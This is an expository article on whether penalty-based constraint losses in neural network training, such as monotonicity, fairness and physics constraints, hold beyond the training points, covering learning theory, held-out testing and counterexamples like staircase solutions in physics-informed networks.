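# Whether constraint losses enforced only on training points generalise to the rest of the input space

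## What a constraint loss is and where it is measured

A constraint loss is a penalty that developers add to a neural network's training to make its outputs follow a rule specified in advance, such as a safety limit, a law of physics or a regulator's requirement. Training changes the network's parameters, its many adjustable numbers, step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss normally measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in a set of labelled examples. A constraint loss measures how badly the outputs break the rule. The rule usually covers every input the network could receive, often infinitely many, but a computer can evaluate the penalty at only finitely many of them. Whether the rule also holds for other inputs depends on the network and on which inputs they are.

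### From a rule to a number

If two credit applicants are alike except that one earns more, the one who earns more should not get the lower credit score. Mathematicians call this property monotonicity, which means that as one quantity rises, the other never falls. According to Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, regulation imposes constraints of this kind in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support.

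In general a constraint has the form

for every input x in a region: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds,

where f is the network, P is a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output. For the credit score, x is a pair of applicants, a and b. P requires that the two agree in everything except income and that b earns at least as much as a. Q requires f(a) ≤ f(b). The region takes in every pair of applicants that the application form can describe, including a great many that no lender has ever seen. Some rules need no condition on the input at all. One example in a survey of the field, Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, is that whatever a network labels as a shark it must also label as a fish.

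Such a rule is either true or false of a given input, and training needs something finer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, so it works only if small changes in the parameters make the loss slightly larger or smaller. A differentiable logic is a set of recipes for turning logical formulas into functions with this property. One of the first for neural networks came from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*. Their recipe for a comparison is

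t ≤ t′ becomes max(0, t − t′).

Let t be a's score and t′ be b's score, and suppose a earns 30,000 dollars and b earns 35,000. If the network scores a at 640 and b at 655, the constraint holds and the loss is max(0, 640 − 655) = 0. If it scores them at 660 and 652, the constraint fails and the loss is max(0, 660 − 652) = 8, the number of points by which a's score exceeds b's. Gradient descent then lowers a's score, raises b's, or does both. A pair that satisfies the constraint by a margin has no effect on training, because small changes in the parameters leave its loss at zero.

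DL2 combines comparisons into larger formulas. The loss of "A and B" is the sum of the two losses, which is zero only when both are zero. The loss of "A or B" is their product, which is zero when either is zero. An if-then rule is equivalent to "not P, or Q", so its loss is also a product. For the broken pair above, "not P" would mean that b earns less than a. With income in thousands of dollars, the loss for "not P" is 5, and the loss for the whole rule is 5 × 8 = 40. With income in dollars, the rule's loss is 40,000. The size of a constraint loss therefore depends on how the formula is written, and only zero has a fixed meaning. Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds for the given inputs and parameters. When the condition on the input describes a simple region, they avoid the product by leaving the condition out of the loss and choosing only inputs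 that meet it.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduces semantic loss, which suits networks that output probabilities. Each output is treated as the probability of an independent yes or no, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw satisfies the constraint. If exactly one of three labels must apply and the network gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, that probability is 0.684 and the loss is about 0.38.

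A constraint can also be an equation. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced physics-informed neural networks, which approximate the solution of a differential equation. Training penalises the network for violating the equation at chosen points, called collocation points. The paper's first example is Burgers' equation, for which the network takes a time and a position and outputs the unknown quantity u. Differentiating the network gives the left-hand side of the equation, which should be zero everywhere, and the penalty is the average of its square over the collocation points. Raissi and colleagues used 100 known values of u, at the starting time and the edges, and 10,000 collocation points, where they needed no known values.

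### From "every input" to an average

Training adds the two kinds of loss together. With n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and m penalty points zⱼ, the inputs at which it computes the constraint loss, it looks for parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ prediction loss at (xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · (1/m) Σⱼ constraint loss at zⱼ,

where λ is a weight that sets how much the constraint counts. The words "for every input" have dropped out, and an average over a finite list has taken their place.

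In *GC-ART*, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a module that adjusts the brightness of an image before it reaches a classifier. The adjustment follows a curve on the interval from 0 to 1, and the curve should never fall, since a falling stretch would make some pixels come out darker than pixels that were originally darker. They define the penalty as an integral of the downward part of the slope over the whole interval, which is zero only if the curve never falls. But their program estimates it on 32 evenly spaced grid points, by comparing the height of the curve at each point with the height at the next and adding up the drops. A dip that recovers between two neighbouring points therefore adds nothing to the penalty. Huang and Huang acknowledge that the penalty discourages falls on the grid but does not guarantee that the curve is monotonic overall.

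Thirty-two points cover a short interval fairly well, but a credit application with twenty fields has 10^20 possible combinations even if each field takes only ten values. Any list of penalty points that is practical to compute leaves nearly all of that space empty, so developers have to decide where to put the points.

Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, measure the constraint loss at the labelled training examples. At each example, they penalise any negative slope of the output with respect to features that should increase it. Physics-informed networks measure the loss at separate points. These need no labels, so developers can keep one set throughout training or draw a new set before each pass through the data, as *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (2022) describes. But Raissi and colleagues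 expected the number of points to become a severe bottleneck in problems with many dimensions.

Another approach is to search near the data for points that violate the constraint. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective in which the penalty for each data point is the largest constraint loss anywhere in a small cube around it. This applies the constraint to every point again, but only inside the cubes. The maximum is approximated by gradient steps, and the objective still averages the results over the data points. For the credit score, this would protect applicants who closely resemble past ones, but it would not help the unusual applicant.

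### Four questions about the same constraint

When somebody reports that a trained network satisfies its constraint, the claim can answer any of four questions.

- Does the constraint hold on the penalty points? For the lender, these are the pairs of applicants at which training computed the penalty, and anyone who has the list can check them.
- Does it hold on new inputs from the training distribution, the probability distribution that produced the training inputs? These would be next month's applicants, if they come from the same population as last year's.
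- Does it hold after a distribution shift, when the inputs in use follow a different distribution? The lender may have opened branches in another country, or a recession may have changed what people earn.
- Does it hold on every input in the region, including pairs of applicants that nobody will ever submit?

If a constraint holds across the whole region, it holds at every training point and new input inside that region. Without further assumptions, satisfying the constraint at some inputs does not guarantee that it holds at others. Learning theory provides some of these assumptions for new inputs from the training distribution. Guaranteeing the constraint across the whole region requires either formal verification, which proves the constraint or returns an input that breaks it, or a model built so that it cannot break the constraint.

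Gupta and colleagues' results suggest how far the answers can differ. After training with the slope penalty, they took each record, moved one feature across its range in the training data while holding the others fixed, and counted the record as a success only if the output never moved the wrong way. The success rate was 85.6% on census data, where the network predicted whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and 98.5% on airline sales data. Most inputs in this test are artificial, such as a real person with somebody else's level of education, so the test goes beyond a fresh sample of people but still covers far less than the whole region. Gupta and colleagues do not give the figure for the same network without the penalty, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty helped. They also argue that some of the failures reflect real patterns in the data, where more education does not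 always go with more income.

### How often and how badly

The violation rate is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, for which the network breaks the constraint. The worst-case violation is the largest breach in a stated region of the input space, even if the input that causes it is rare.

An average loss determines neither the violation rate nor the largest breach. If the average over 10,000 pairs of applicants is 0.01 points, one pair may be off by 100 points and the rest correct, which gives a violation rate of 0.01%. Alternatively, every pair may be off by 0.01 points, which gives a violation rate of 100%. This matters because training rarely reduces the loss to zero. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) call DL2's theorem about zero loss "of little use" because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. They accept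 that lowering the loss improves satisfaction in experiments, but the theorem does not explain why.

Power-grid engineers have measured the difference between typical and worst-case violations. They train neural networks to predict how a grid should run at a given demand, and add penalties to the loss for exceeding limits on voltages, generator output and line currents. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, note that these penalties encourage safe settings but provide no formal guarantee. They define the worst-case violation as the maximum over the whole input domain, and warn that a test sample (5,000 cases in their study) may miss the rare inputs with the most severe violations.

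In an earlier study of such networks, *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), the worst-case figures were up to two orders of magnitude larger than the test-set averages. This somewhat overstates the gap, since a maximum always exceeds an average. In a fairer comparison from the same study, the worst breach in the region was on average 6.7 times larger than the worst breach on any training or test sample, and at most 32.7 times larger. So even a developer who had checked the worst case in all the available data would have underestimated the worst breach in the region, usually by a factor of several.

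How badly a constraint can be violated between samples depends on how abruptly the output can change. A Lipschitz constant limits this change. It is a number K such that the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. If K is small, a constraint that holds with a margin at one point also holds for some distance around it. If K is very large or unknown, a constraint that holds at a penalty point gives little assurance about nearby inputs.

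### Why developers use a method without a guarantee

Researchers who design constraint losses already recognise this limit. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote in 2022 that loss-based methods "obviously cannot guarantee the satisfaction of the constraints", and contrasted them with methods that act directly on the outputs. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) likewise states that no training method can by itself ensure that a network without a special architecture is monotonic across the entire input space. A separate check after training may still show that a particular network is monotonic.

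The survey's reasons for using the methods anyway are that they can learn from less data and can use unlabelled inputs. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from only 100 labelled images, and it reached an accuracy of 78.5%. When they added a semantic loss, with the rule that every image, labelled or not, shows exactly one digit, accuracy rose to 98.4%. The constraint was useful there because it supplied information about the task, and it mattered little whether the network might still violate it on some unusual image. Such a violation would matter more to a lender bound by a monotonicity rule.

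Constraint losses are also convenient. Flinkow and colleagues point out that a differentiable logic assumes nothing about the model's architecture or the kind of data, so developers can add a constraint to a training program they already have. Training with a constraint loss can also be faster than training a model with the constraint built into its structure. On the census data, Gupta and colleagues compared their penalty with a deep lattice network, whose structure guarantees monotonicity. The lattice network passed their sweep on every record and was slightly better at distinguishing high earners from low ones, but it took about an hour and a half to train, compared with less than six minutes for the network with the penalty.

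## Theory: new inputs from the training distribution

Suppose a network satisfied its constraint on last year's credit applicants and must now score this year's. If both groups are random draws from the same population, the results on the old applicants limit how often the network is likely to violate the constraint on the new ones. Learning theory, the mathematical study of such limits, long focused on prediction errors and treated constraints only in special cases. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) extended it to constraints in general.

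### A learning theorem for constraints

Chamon and Ribeiro begin with the problem that a developer would ideally solve:

minimise the average of ℓ₀ over D₀, subject to

- average constraints: the average of ℓᵢ over Dᵢ is at most cᵢ;
- pointwise constraints: ℓⱼ is at most cⱼ on almost every input from Dⱼ.

Here ℓ₀ is the prediction loss, the other ℓs are constraint losses, each c is a limit the developer sets, and each D is a probability distribution. An average constraint lets low losses on some inputs offset high losses on others. A pointwise constraint applies to each input separately, as the lender's monotonicity rule does. "Almost every" means any exceptions have total probability zero.

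Developers can't solve this problem exactly because they have only samples from the distributions. The usual goal in learning theory is therefore a model that is probably approximately correct, or PAC. A class of models is PAC learnable if, for any error ε and any risk of failure δ, a learner with enough samples can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose average loss is within ε of the best in the class. Chamon and Ribeiro define PACC learning, where the extra C stands for "constrained". The same model must also not exceed any limit on an average by more than ε, and it must satisfy each pointwise constraint on a set of inputs that has probability at least 1 − ε.

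Their first theorem states that every PAC learnable class is also PACC learnable, provided the losses are bounded. The learner minimises the prediction loss on the sample while satisfying the constraints on the sample. It needs this many samples from each distribution:

N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

C is a fixed constant, and d is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of the class as the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way using two labels. The formula has the same form as the one for learning without constraints, so in this sense constraints do not increase the amount of data needed.

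For a class with d = 1,000, an error of 0.01 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 10 million times C samples. Halving the error quadruples the number. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so for a network with millions of parameters the formula usually requires more data than is available. The theorem helps to explain why networks that satisfy a constraint on a sample also satisfy it on new inputs, but it can seldom guarantee this for a particular large network.

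Even with enough data, the theorem guarantees less than a pointwise constraint requires. It limits the fraction of inputs on which the network violates the constraint, but not the size of the violations. With ε = 0.01, the network may violate the constraint on 1% of inputs, so a lender comparing 200,000 pairs of applicants could find 2,000 pairs in the wrong order. More data reduces ε but never brings it to zero.

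### A distribution for each constraint

The modeller chooses the distribution in a constraint, and it need not be the one that produced the labelled examples. Because the penalty can be computed without labels, a lender could draw pairs of applicants uniformly from everything the application form allows. The theorem would then limit the violation rate among such pairs, but it would give no separate limit for real applicants, who might all fall within the exceptional 1%.

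Chamon and Ribeiro used this freedom to protect an image classifier against tampering. With standard training on pictures of clothing, their network classified 93.5% of new images correctly, but it misclassified all of them after an attack program made small changes chosen to mislead it. They treated the output of a weaker attack program as samples from an "adversarial" distribution and limited the network's average loss on that distribution. The network became more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. The theory covers new images from the attack used in training, while the evidence that the network also became more robust to the stronger attack is experimental.

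### Why a low total loss is not enough

The theorem assumes a learner that satisfies the constraints on its sample. Training with a constraint loss usually minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the constraint loss instead. Classical learning theory applies to this total, but Chamon and Ribeiro point out that guarantees for the total do not necessarily extend to the constraint.

Suppose that λ is 1 and that theory limits the total loss on new inputs to 0.20. One network could reach that total with a prediction loss of 0.20 and no constraint loss, and another with a prediction loss of 0.12 and a constraint loss of 0.08. Neither part can be negative, so the constraint loss cannot exceed 0.20 either, but that limit is of little use for a quantity that should be close to zero.

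In convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl, a suitable weight λ leads to the best solution that meets the constraint. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, so raising λ may not solve the problem. There may be no fixed weight that produces a network that both satisfies the constraint and predicts well. With several constraints, the weights also affect one another.

The dual method adjusts the weights during training instead. It gives each average constraint its own weight and repeats two steps:

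1. Train the network with the current weights.
2. Measure each constraint on the sample and set its new weight to max(0, old weight + η · (average constraint loss − c)), where η is a small step size.

The weight on a constraint keeps rising while the constraint is violated, and falls towards zero when the network satisfies it by a margin. For a pointwise constraint, each sample has its own weight, so correctly ordered pairs of applicants cannot offset a badly ordered one.

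Chamon and Ribeiro prove that solving the dual problem gives a "near-PACC" result. The constraints hold approximately, as before, but the prediction loss may exceed the best possible value by an additional amount,

ε₀ = (1 + W) · M · ν,

which no quantity of data removes. W is the sum of the ideal weights and is large when the constraints are costly to satisfy. M is a Lipschitz constant for the losses, and ν measures how closely the network can imitate the models in a larger, convex class. The proof requires losses that are convex in the network's output, and a network that can meet every constraint with room to spare. Their convergence result for the two-step procedure also requires the first step to come close to the best possible parameters. In their experiments they shortened that step to one pass through the data, which the convergence result does not cover.

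The shortened version still worked well with a small network on the census income task. Without a constraint, reversing the recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8% of the people in the test set. With a pointwise constraint against such changes, it changed the prediction for less than 1%. Larger weights marked training examples where the constraint was harder to satisfy, and non-white people, married people and people born outside the United States were overrepresented among the fifth of examples with the largest weights.

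### Later versions of the guarantee

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, removed the term ε₀. They use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds to the dual method a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. This lets both the excess prediction loss and the excess over each constraint's limit become as small as desired with enough data. The proof requires smooth losses and a smooth network, which rules out the popular ReLU units. It also makes assumptions, which researchers usually take for granted, about the slope and curvature of the losses at the best solution.

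In tests on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, flipping gender changed 7.6% of predictions by the final network from the ordinary dual method, and 1.5% of predictions with the augmented method. Choosing at random among many networks saved during ordinary dual training gave similar results to the augmented method, but it requires storing and running all of them.

Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, question whether a developer can know in advance how many samples are needed. The dual theorems assume that some model meets the constraints with room to spare. The amount of room depends on the distributions, and they argue that the number of samples needed therefore does too. For the very flexible kernel models they study, they prove that no single sample size is sufficient for every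 distribution, even without constraints. They therefore adopt a weaker definition of learnability, in which learning always succeeds with enough data, but the amount needed may depend on distributions that the developer does not know.

They also identify a difficulty with the constraints themselves. At the best weights, several models may have nearly the same weighted loss, even though some violate a constraint and others satisfy it by a margin. The solution of the dual problem determines only an average of their violations, so the one model the developer receives may violate the constraint. Rahimi and colleagues measure this effect with a number called the closure-realization gap. Their guarantee is exact when the gap is zero, but otherwise a violation may remain that more data cannot remove. Chamon and Ribeiro had described the remaining error in their own result as reducing predictive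 quality without affecting the constraints. The two papers from 2025 and 2026 treat only average constraints, so neither improves the guarantee for a rule meant to hold on each input.

### Constraints that overfit

A flexible model can overfit by fitting accidents of its training sample that new data do not share, and it can overfit a constraint in the same way. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) found that a classifier that meets a fairness target on its training examples does not quite meet it on new examples from the same distribution.

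They tested four datasets. On COMPAS, for example, the constraint applied to people who did reoffend. The share of them whom the network predicted to reoffend could be at most 5 percentage points higher in any of four overlapping groups (Black, White, female and male) than overall. These constraints apply to averages, not to individual predictions. For COMPAS and the census data, the researchers used neural networks larger than the task needed so that overfitting would be visible.

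The table gives the largest breach of any constraint in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs. A negative number means the model met every constraint with some margin. "One dataset" is the usual method, which uses all the training data for everything. "Two datasets" is the remedy Cotter and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | No constraint, new data | One dataset, training data | One dataset, new data | Two datasets, new data | Prediction error on new data, one → two datasets |
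|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 30.0 | 0 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% → 19.9% |
| Business listings | 27.8 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% → 22.1% |
| Census income | 7.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% → 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% → 37.8% |

On Communities and Crime, where a simple linear model predicted which places have high crime rates, most of the benefit carried over to new data, and the constraint reduced the breach there from 30.0 points to 2.2. Very little carried over on COMPAS, where the network met the constraint in training but broke it by 3.8 points on new people, hardly better than the 4.6 points of a network trained without it. The COMPAS network had 4,110 training examples, while the census network had 32,561 and the same number of hidden units. In theory, the gap between training and new data shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so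 the census gap should be smaller by a factor of 2.8. The observed gaps were 4.3 points on COMPAS and 1.1 on the census data, a factor of 3.9, which is a reasonable match given that the constraints differ too.

A more drastic failure comes from combinatorial optimisation, where each input is a whole problem. For example, a network might receive a map of possible sites and have to choose exactly 20 of them for warehouses, a limit called a cardinality constraint. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied ways to make networks respect such limits in *Towards One-shot Neural Combinatorial Solvers*. One of them later wrote in a Towards Data Science article, *How to Encode Constraints to the Output of Neural Networks*, that with a penalty-based method the network kept to the constraints on the training problems, but on the test problems they were "almost completely lost". The article gives no figures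 and does not explain how the test problems relate to the training problems, so it is weaker evidence than the fairness experiments.

Other researchers have had better results with penalties. The method that the study criticised comes from Karalias and Loukas's *Erdos Goes Neural* (2020), where it respected the constraint on every test problem in experiments on finding the largest group of mutually connected members in a network. A different kind of penalty led to violations in at least 78% of the problems built from Twitter data. *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) argues that a properly derived penalty can also handle cardinality constraints. How well a penalty generalises therefore seems to depend heavily on its design. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the penalty with a layer that builds the limit into the network's output.

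### A separate dataset for the constraint

The remedy in the table's fifth column resembles the common practice of choosing a model's settings on data it did not train on. Cotter and colleagues split the training data in half. They train the network's parameters on the first half, using the current constraint weights, and adjust those weights on the second half. If the network violates a constraint on the second half, they raise that constraint's weight, so the next round of training on the first half puts more emphasis on it.

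This reduces overfitting because the second half of the data influences the network only through the constraint weights. A network may have millions of parameters that can fit the quirks of a sample, but eight constraints need only a handful of weights. Cotter and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the violation on the second half and the violation on new data. The bound grows with the number of constraints, shrinks as the second half gets larger, and does not depend on the network's complexity. It covers idealised versions of the algorithm, but not the simpler versions used in the experiments.

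The breach on new COMPAS data fell from 3.8 points to 0.4, while the prediction error rose by 2.5 points, presumably in part because the parameters now depended on half as many examples. In a simulated task, the benefit was greatest for the largest network and smallest for a linear model, which is consistent with the explanation. Splitting the data did not help with the business listings, where Google's task was to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same business, because the model failed to satisfy the constraints even on the data used to impose them.

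### What 10,000 clean tests prove

A developer who keeps some inputs out of training can use them to bound the violation rate, regardless of the network's complexity. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violation in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. A lender who tests the finished network on 10,000 fresh pairs of applicants and finds no violation can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03%.

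The inputs must be fresh. If the lender finds violations, retrains the network and tests it again on the same pairs, the calculation no longer applies, because those pairs have influenced the training. The bound also does not limit the worst-case violation.

The same test also gives some protection against a distribution shift, if the lender knows how large the shift is. If no pair of applicants is more than 100 times more likely under the new distribution than under the old one, then in the worst case every pair that violates the rule becomes 100 times more likely, and their total probability rises from at most 0.03% to at most 3%. If the new distribution includes pairs that had zero probability before, there is no bound, because the test could not have included those pairs.

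### Returning no model

Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, make a held-out test part of the learning procedure. The algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data, then uses the rest to compute a high-confidence upper bound on the constraint violation. If the bound is below the user's limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

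A lender might demand a violation rate of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Ten thousand tests without a violation would be enough, since they give a bound of 0.03%. With only 1,000 such tests, the bound is 0.3%, and the algorithm would withhold the model even though it had no violations. This can happen often when data are scarce or limits are strict. In experiments reported in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty, an algorithm of this type, found no solution in up to five of ten runs at a given limit.

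Giguere and colleagues extended the approach to demographic shift, in which the proportions of groups in the population change. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes their algorithm, Shifty. The user supplies the new proportions, or a range for each, and the algorithm computes its upper bound for the new population. Suppose the tests limit the violation rate to 1% for applicants under 60 and to 6% for older ones. If a tenth of applicants are older, the overall bound is 1.5%. If half of future applicants are older, it rises to 3.5%. The older group's share would then be five times as large, so the general calculation with likelihood ratios would give 7.5%. Knowing what kind of shift to expect more than halves the bound, as long as the applicants within each age group stay the same.

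*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) assumes less about the cause of a shift and bounds how much a group-fairness violation can grow when the shift stays within a given size. Developers can also train for a range of shifts. The method in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) repeatedly finds the weighting of the training examples, within set limits, that makes the classifier most unfair, then trains the classifier to do better under it. This makes rare applicants count for more, but it cannot add kinds of applicants missing from the sample.

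## Theory: inputs away from the training points

Guarantees for new inputs from the training distribution rely on the penalty points and the new inputs coming from the same distribution. They don't extend to inputs that this distribution never produces, or to every input in a region. A network can violate its constraint between two penalty points if its output changes quickly enough there, or far outside the data, where no penalty constrained how its output changes. A zero penalty on the training points can therefore be misleading, though under some conditions a finite set of points is enough to guarantee the constraint elsewhere.

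### Gaps between the points

Suppose a rule requires that f(x) never fall as x rises, and that the penalty points are the integers. The function

f(x) = sin(2πx)

has the slope 2π cos(2πx), which equals 2π, or about 6.28, at every integer. A penalty on negative slopes is therefore zero. Yet the function falls on half of the line, from a quarter of the way between two integers to three quarters of the way, and at the midpoint its slope is −6.28.

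An extra penalty point at 0.5 would detect this violation, but other functions could still satisfy the constraint at every point and violate it in between. If the points are 1/N apart, sin(2πNx) has a positive slope at all of them but falls on half of the line, N times as steeply as sin(2πx). Labels at the same points may not help either. The original sine is 0 at every integer, so it fits labels of 0 as well as a constant function does, even though only the constant satisfies the constraint everywhere. For any finite set of points, regularly spaced or not, one can take a function that satisfies the constraint and add a dip narrow enough to fit between two of them.

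These are functions chosen to make trouble, and a network of limited size, trained on a sensible loss, might never come near one. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, investigated this for physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), where the constraint is a differential equation. Their first example is an object slowed by friction. Its position u over time satisfies

m·u″ + γ·u′ = 0,

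where m is its mass and γ measures the friction. The loss is the average squared error at n noisy measurements of the position plus the usual penalty for violating the equation at the collocation points.

Doumèche and colleagues prove that there are sequences of ordinary networks for which this training loss tends to zero while the average squared violation of the equation over the whole time interval tends to infinity. Such a sequence exists for every choice of collocation points if at least two measurements differ and each hidden layer has at least n − 1 units.

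The outputs of the networks in the proof approach a staircase function. Around each collocation point the output is almost constant, meaning the object stands still, so both derivatives are almost zero and the equation holds. The output reaches the measured positions by jumping between collocation points. If a jump of height 1 takes a time w, the speed during the jump is about 1/w, and the square of the speed adds about w × 1/w² = 1/w to the total violation. This grows without limit as the jump gets narrower, and the term with the acceleration u″ grows even faster.

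In the second example, a wire starts with a warm patch in the middle and has both ends held at zero temperature. The heat should spread and fade gradually. But a network can predict the correct temperatures at the start and zero everywhere from an instant later. A wire at zero temperature throughout satisfies the heat equation, so the penalty at the collocation points is close to zero even though the network has not learned how the wire cools.

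The proofs do not depend on where the points lie, so a regular grid is no safer than a random sample. They extend to any equation that holds wherever the solution is locally constant, which includes the standard equations for waves, electromagnetism and fluid flow. A slope penalty for monotonicity fails in the same way, because a staircase that is flat at every penalty point has zero penalty whether its steps between the points go up or down.

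The theorem shows that such networks exist, not that gradient descent finds them. The steps become vertical only if the parameters grow without limit, but training normally starts from small parameters and stops after a while. Still, the training loss alone cannot rule out the staircases. Doumèche and colleagues cite four earlier papers that noted this weakness and added some form of regularisation to improve their results.

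### Repairing the loss

A staircase needs very large parameters, so a natural remedy is to penalise their size. Ridge regularisation does this by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Doumèche and colleagues prove that, for a given architecture, a bound on ‖θ‖ also bounds the network's output and each of its derivatives, which limits how steep the network can be.

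They then show that a suitable ridge penalty restores the connection between the sample and the whole domain. Let N be the number of collocation points or the number of points on the boundary, whichever is smaller. If

λ = N^(−κ), with κ = 1 / (12 + 4H(1 + (2 + H)q)),

where H is the number of hidden layers and q measures the complexity of the equation, then as N grows the loss over the whole domain tends to the lowest value that networks of that size can reach. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), which restates the result, points out that deep learning libraries already offer this penalty under the name of weight decay.

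The prescribed penalty shrinks very slowly. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a network with two hidden layers, κ is 1/116. With a million points λ is still 0.89, and reaching 0.5 would take about 8 × 10^34 points. In practice the penalty is therefore nearly constant and rather heavy, which may keep the network from fitting the equation closely. The theorem gives a sufficient rate, so a lighter penalty may also work, but the proof would not apply to it.

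The result also concerns the average squared violation, which can be small even when the violation is large in a small region. A small average violation does not by itself mean that the network is close to the true solution. Doumèche and colleagues add a second penalty, on the size of the network's derivatives, and prove that the network then converges to the true solution for linear equations.

### Zero on a sample and zero on average everywhere

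A zero average over a sample leaves the gaps open, but a zero average over the whole domain can close them. The two are easy to confuse because both appear in papers as "the penalty". Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, argues from the second. A catastrophe bond repays its investors unless losses from disasters reach a trigger. Seow proves that, in the model used, the bond's price never rises with the frequency of catastrophes or the interest rate, and never falls as the trigger rises. A network that predicts prices should behave the same way, so Seow proposes a penalty with one term for each rule. The term for the frequency a is

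E_ν[max(0, ∂C/∂a)],

where C is the predicted price and E_ν is the average over a probability distribution ν that gives every part of the domain a positive probability.

If the price rises with a at some input and its slope is continuous, the price also rises with a in a small neighbourhood of that input. The distribution gives this neighbourhood a positive probability, so the average penalty is positive. Therefore, if the average penalty is exactly zero, the network does not violate the rule anywhere in the domain. For the sine function and a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, the average penalty is 2, although the penalty is zero at every integer.

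The argument is correct, but it is about an integral over infinitely many inputs, which a program would have to replace with a finite sum. Seow never computed the penalty and lists training with it as future work. If the sum were zero over 10,000 inputs, the rule would hold on those inputs. If they were a held-out sample from ν, the result would also put an upper bound on the violation rate under ν, but it would not rule out violations on other inputs.

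Even the exact integral of the penalty guarantees that a rule holds everywhere only if it is exactly zero, and for some rules the guarantee also depends on the continuity assumption. Suppose a curve must never bend downwards, and training penalises negative second derivatives. A ReLU network, built from units that output max(0, input), can represent f(x) = −|x| with two units. This function bends downwards at 0, where its second derivative does not exist. Its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so the average penalty is zero under any distribution with a density. Doumèche and colleagues give a related reason for using smooth units in PINNs. The higher derivatives of ReLU networks vanish, so a penalty on them cannot constrain the network.

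Seow also proves that, as the penalty weights grow, the best value of the penalised problem approaches the best value reachable by any network that satisfies the constraints. The proof assumes that a sequence of parameters whose loss approaches the minimum has a convergent subsequence. The staircases fail this assumption because their parameters grow without bound. The assumption is reasonable if a ridge penalty, a fixed limit or something similar keeps the parameters bounded.

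None of the models Seow trained had a monotonicity penalty. One was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a flexible curve for each connection between units. Its average relative error on 90,000 new simulated prices was only 0.403%, but its price wavered slightly as the interest rate rose, which broke the monotonicity rule. An ordinary feedforward network, with an error of 0.378%, gave smooth curves that moved in the right direction. These checks vary one input at a time, so they cover only a few lines through the domain. The interest rate curves also used a trigger of 5 billion dollars, below the training minimum of 7 billion. At triggers below the training range, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network and a formula derived from it priced some bonds slightly above their face value of 1,000, but the ordinary network did not.

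### Straight lines far from the data

A constraint can hold at every point of the training region, with no gaps, and still fail outside it. The function

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x

satisfies 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, with at least 0.2 to spare. It crosses 1 at x ≈ 1.33, and at x = 5 its value is 3.2, which exceeds the limit by 2.2. The violation grows by 0.6 with every further unit of distance.

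The output of a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line it eventually becomes linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that this happens quickly for two-layer networks in an idealised setting, where the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and at distance t it differs from that constant by an amount of order 1/t. In their experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the output just outside the training range.

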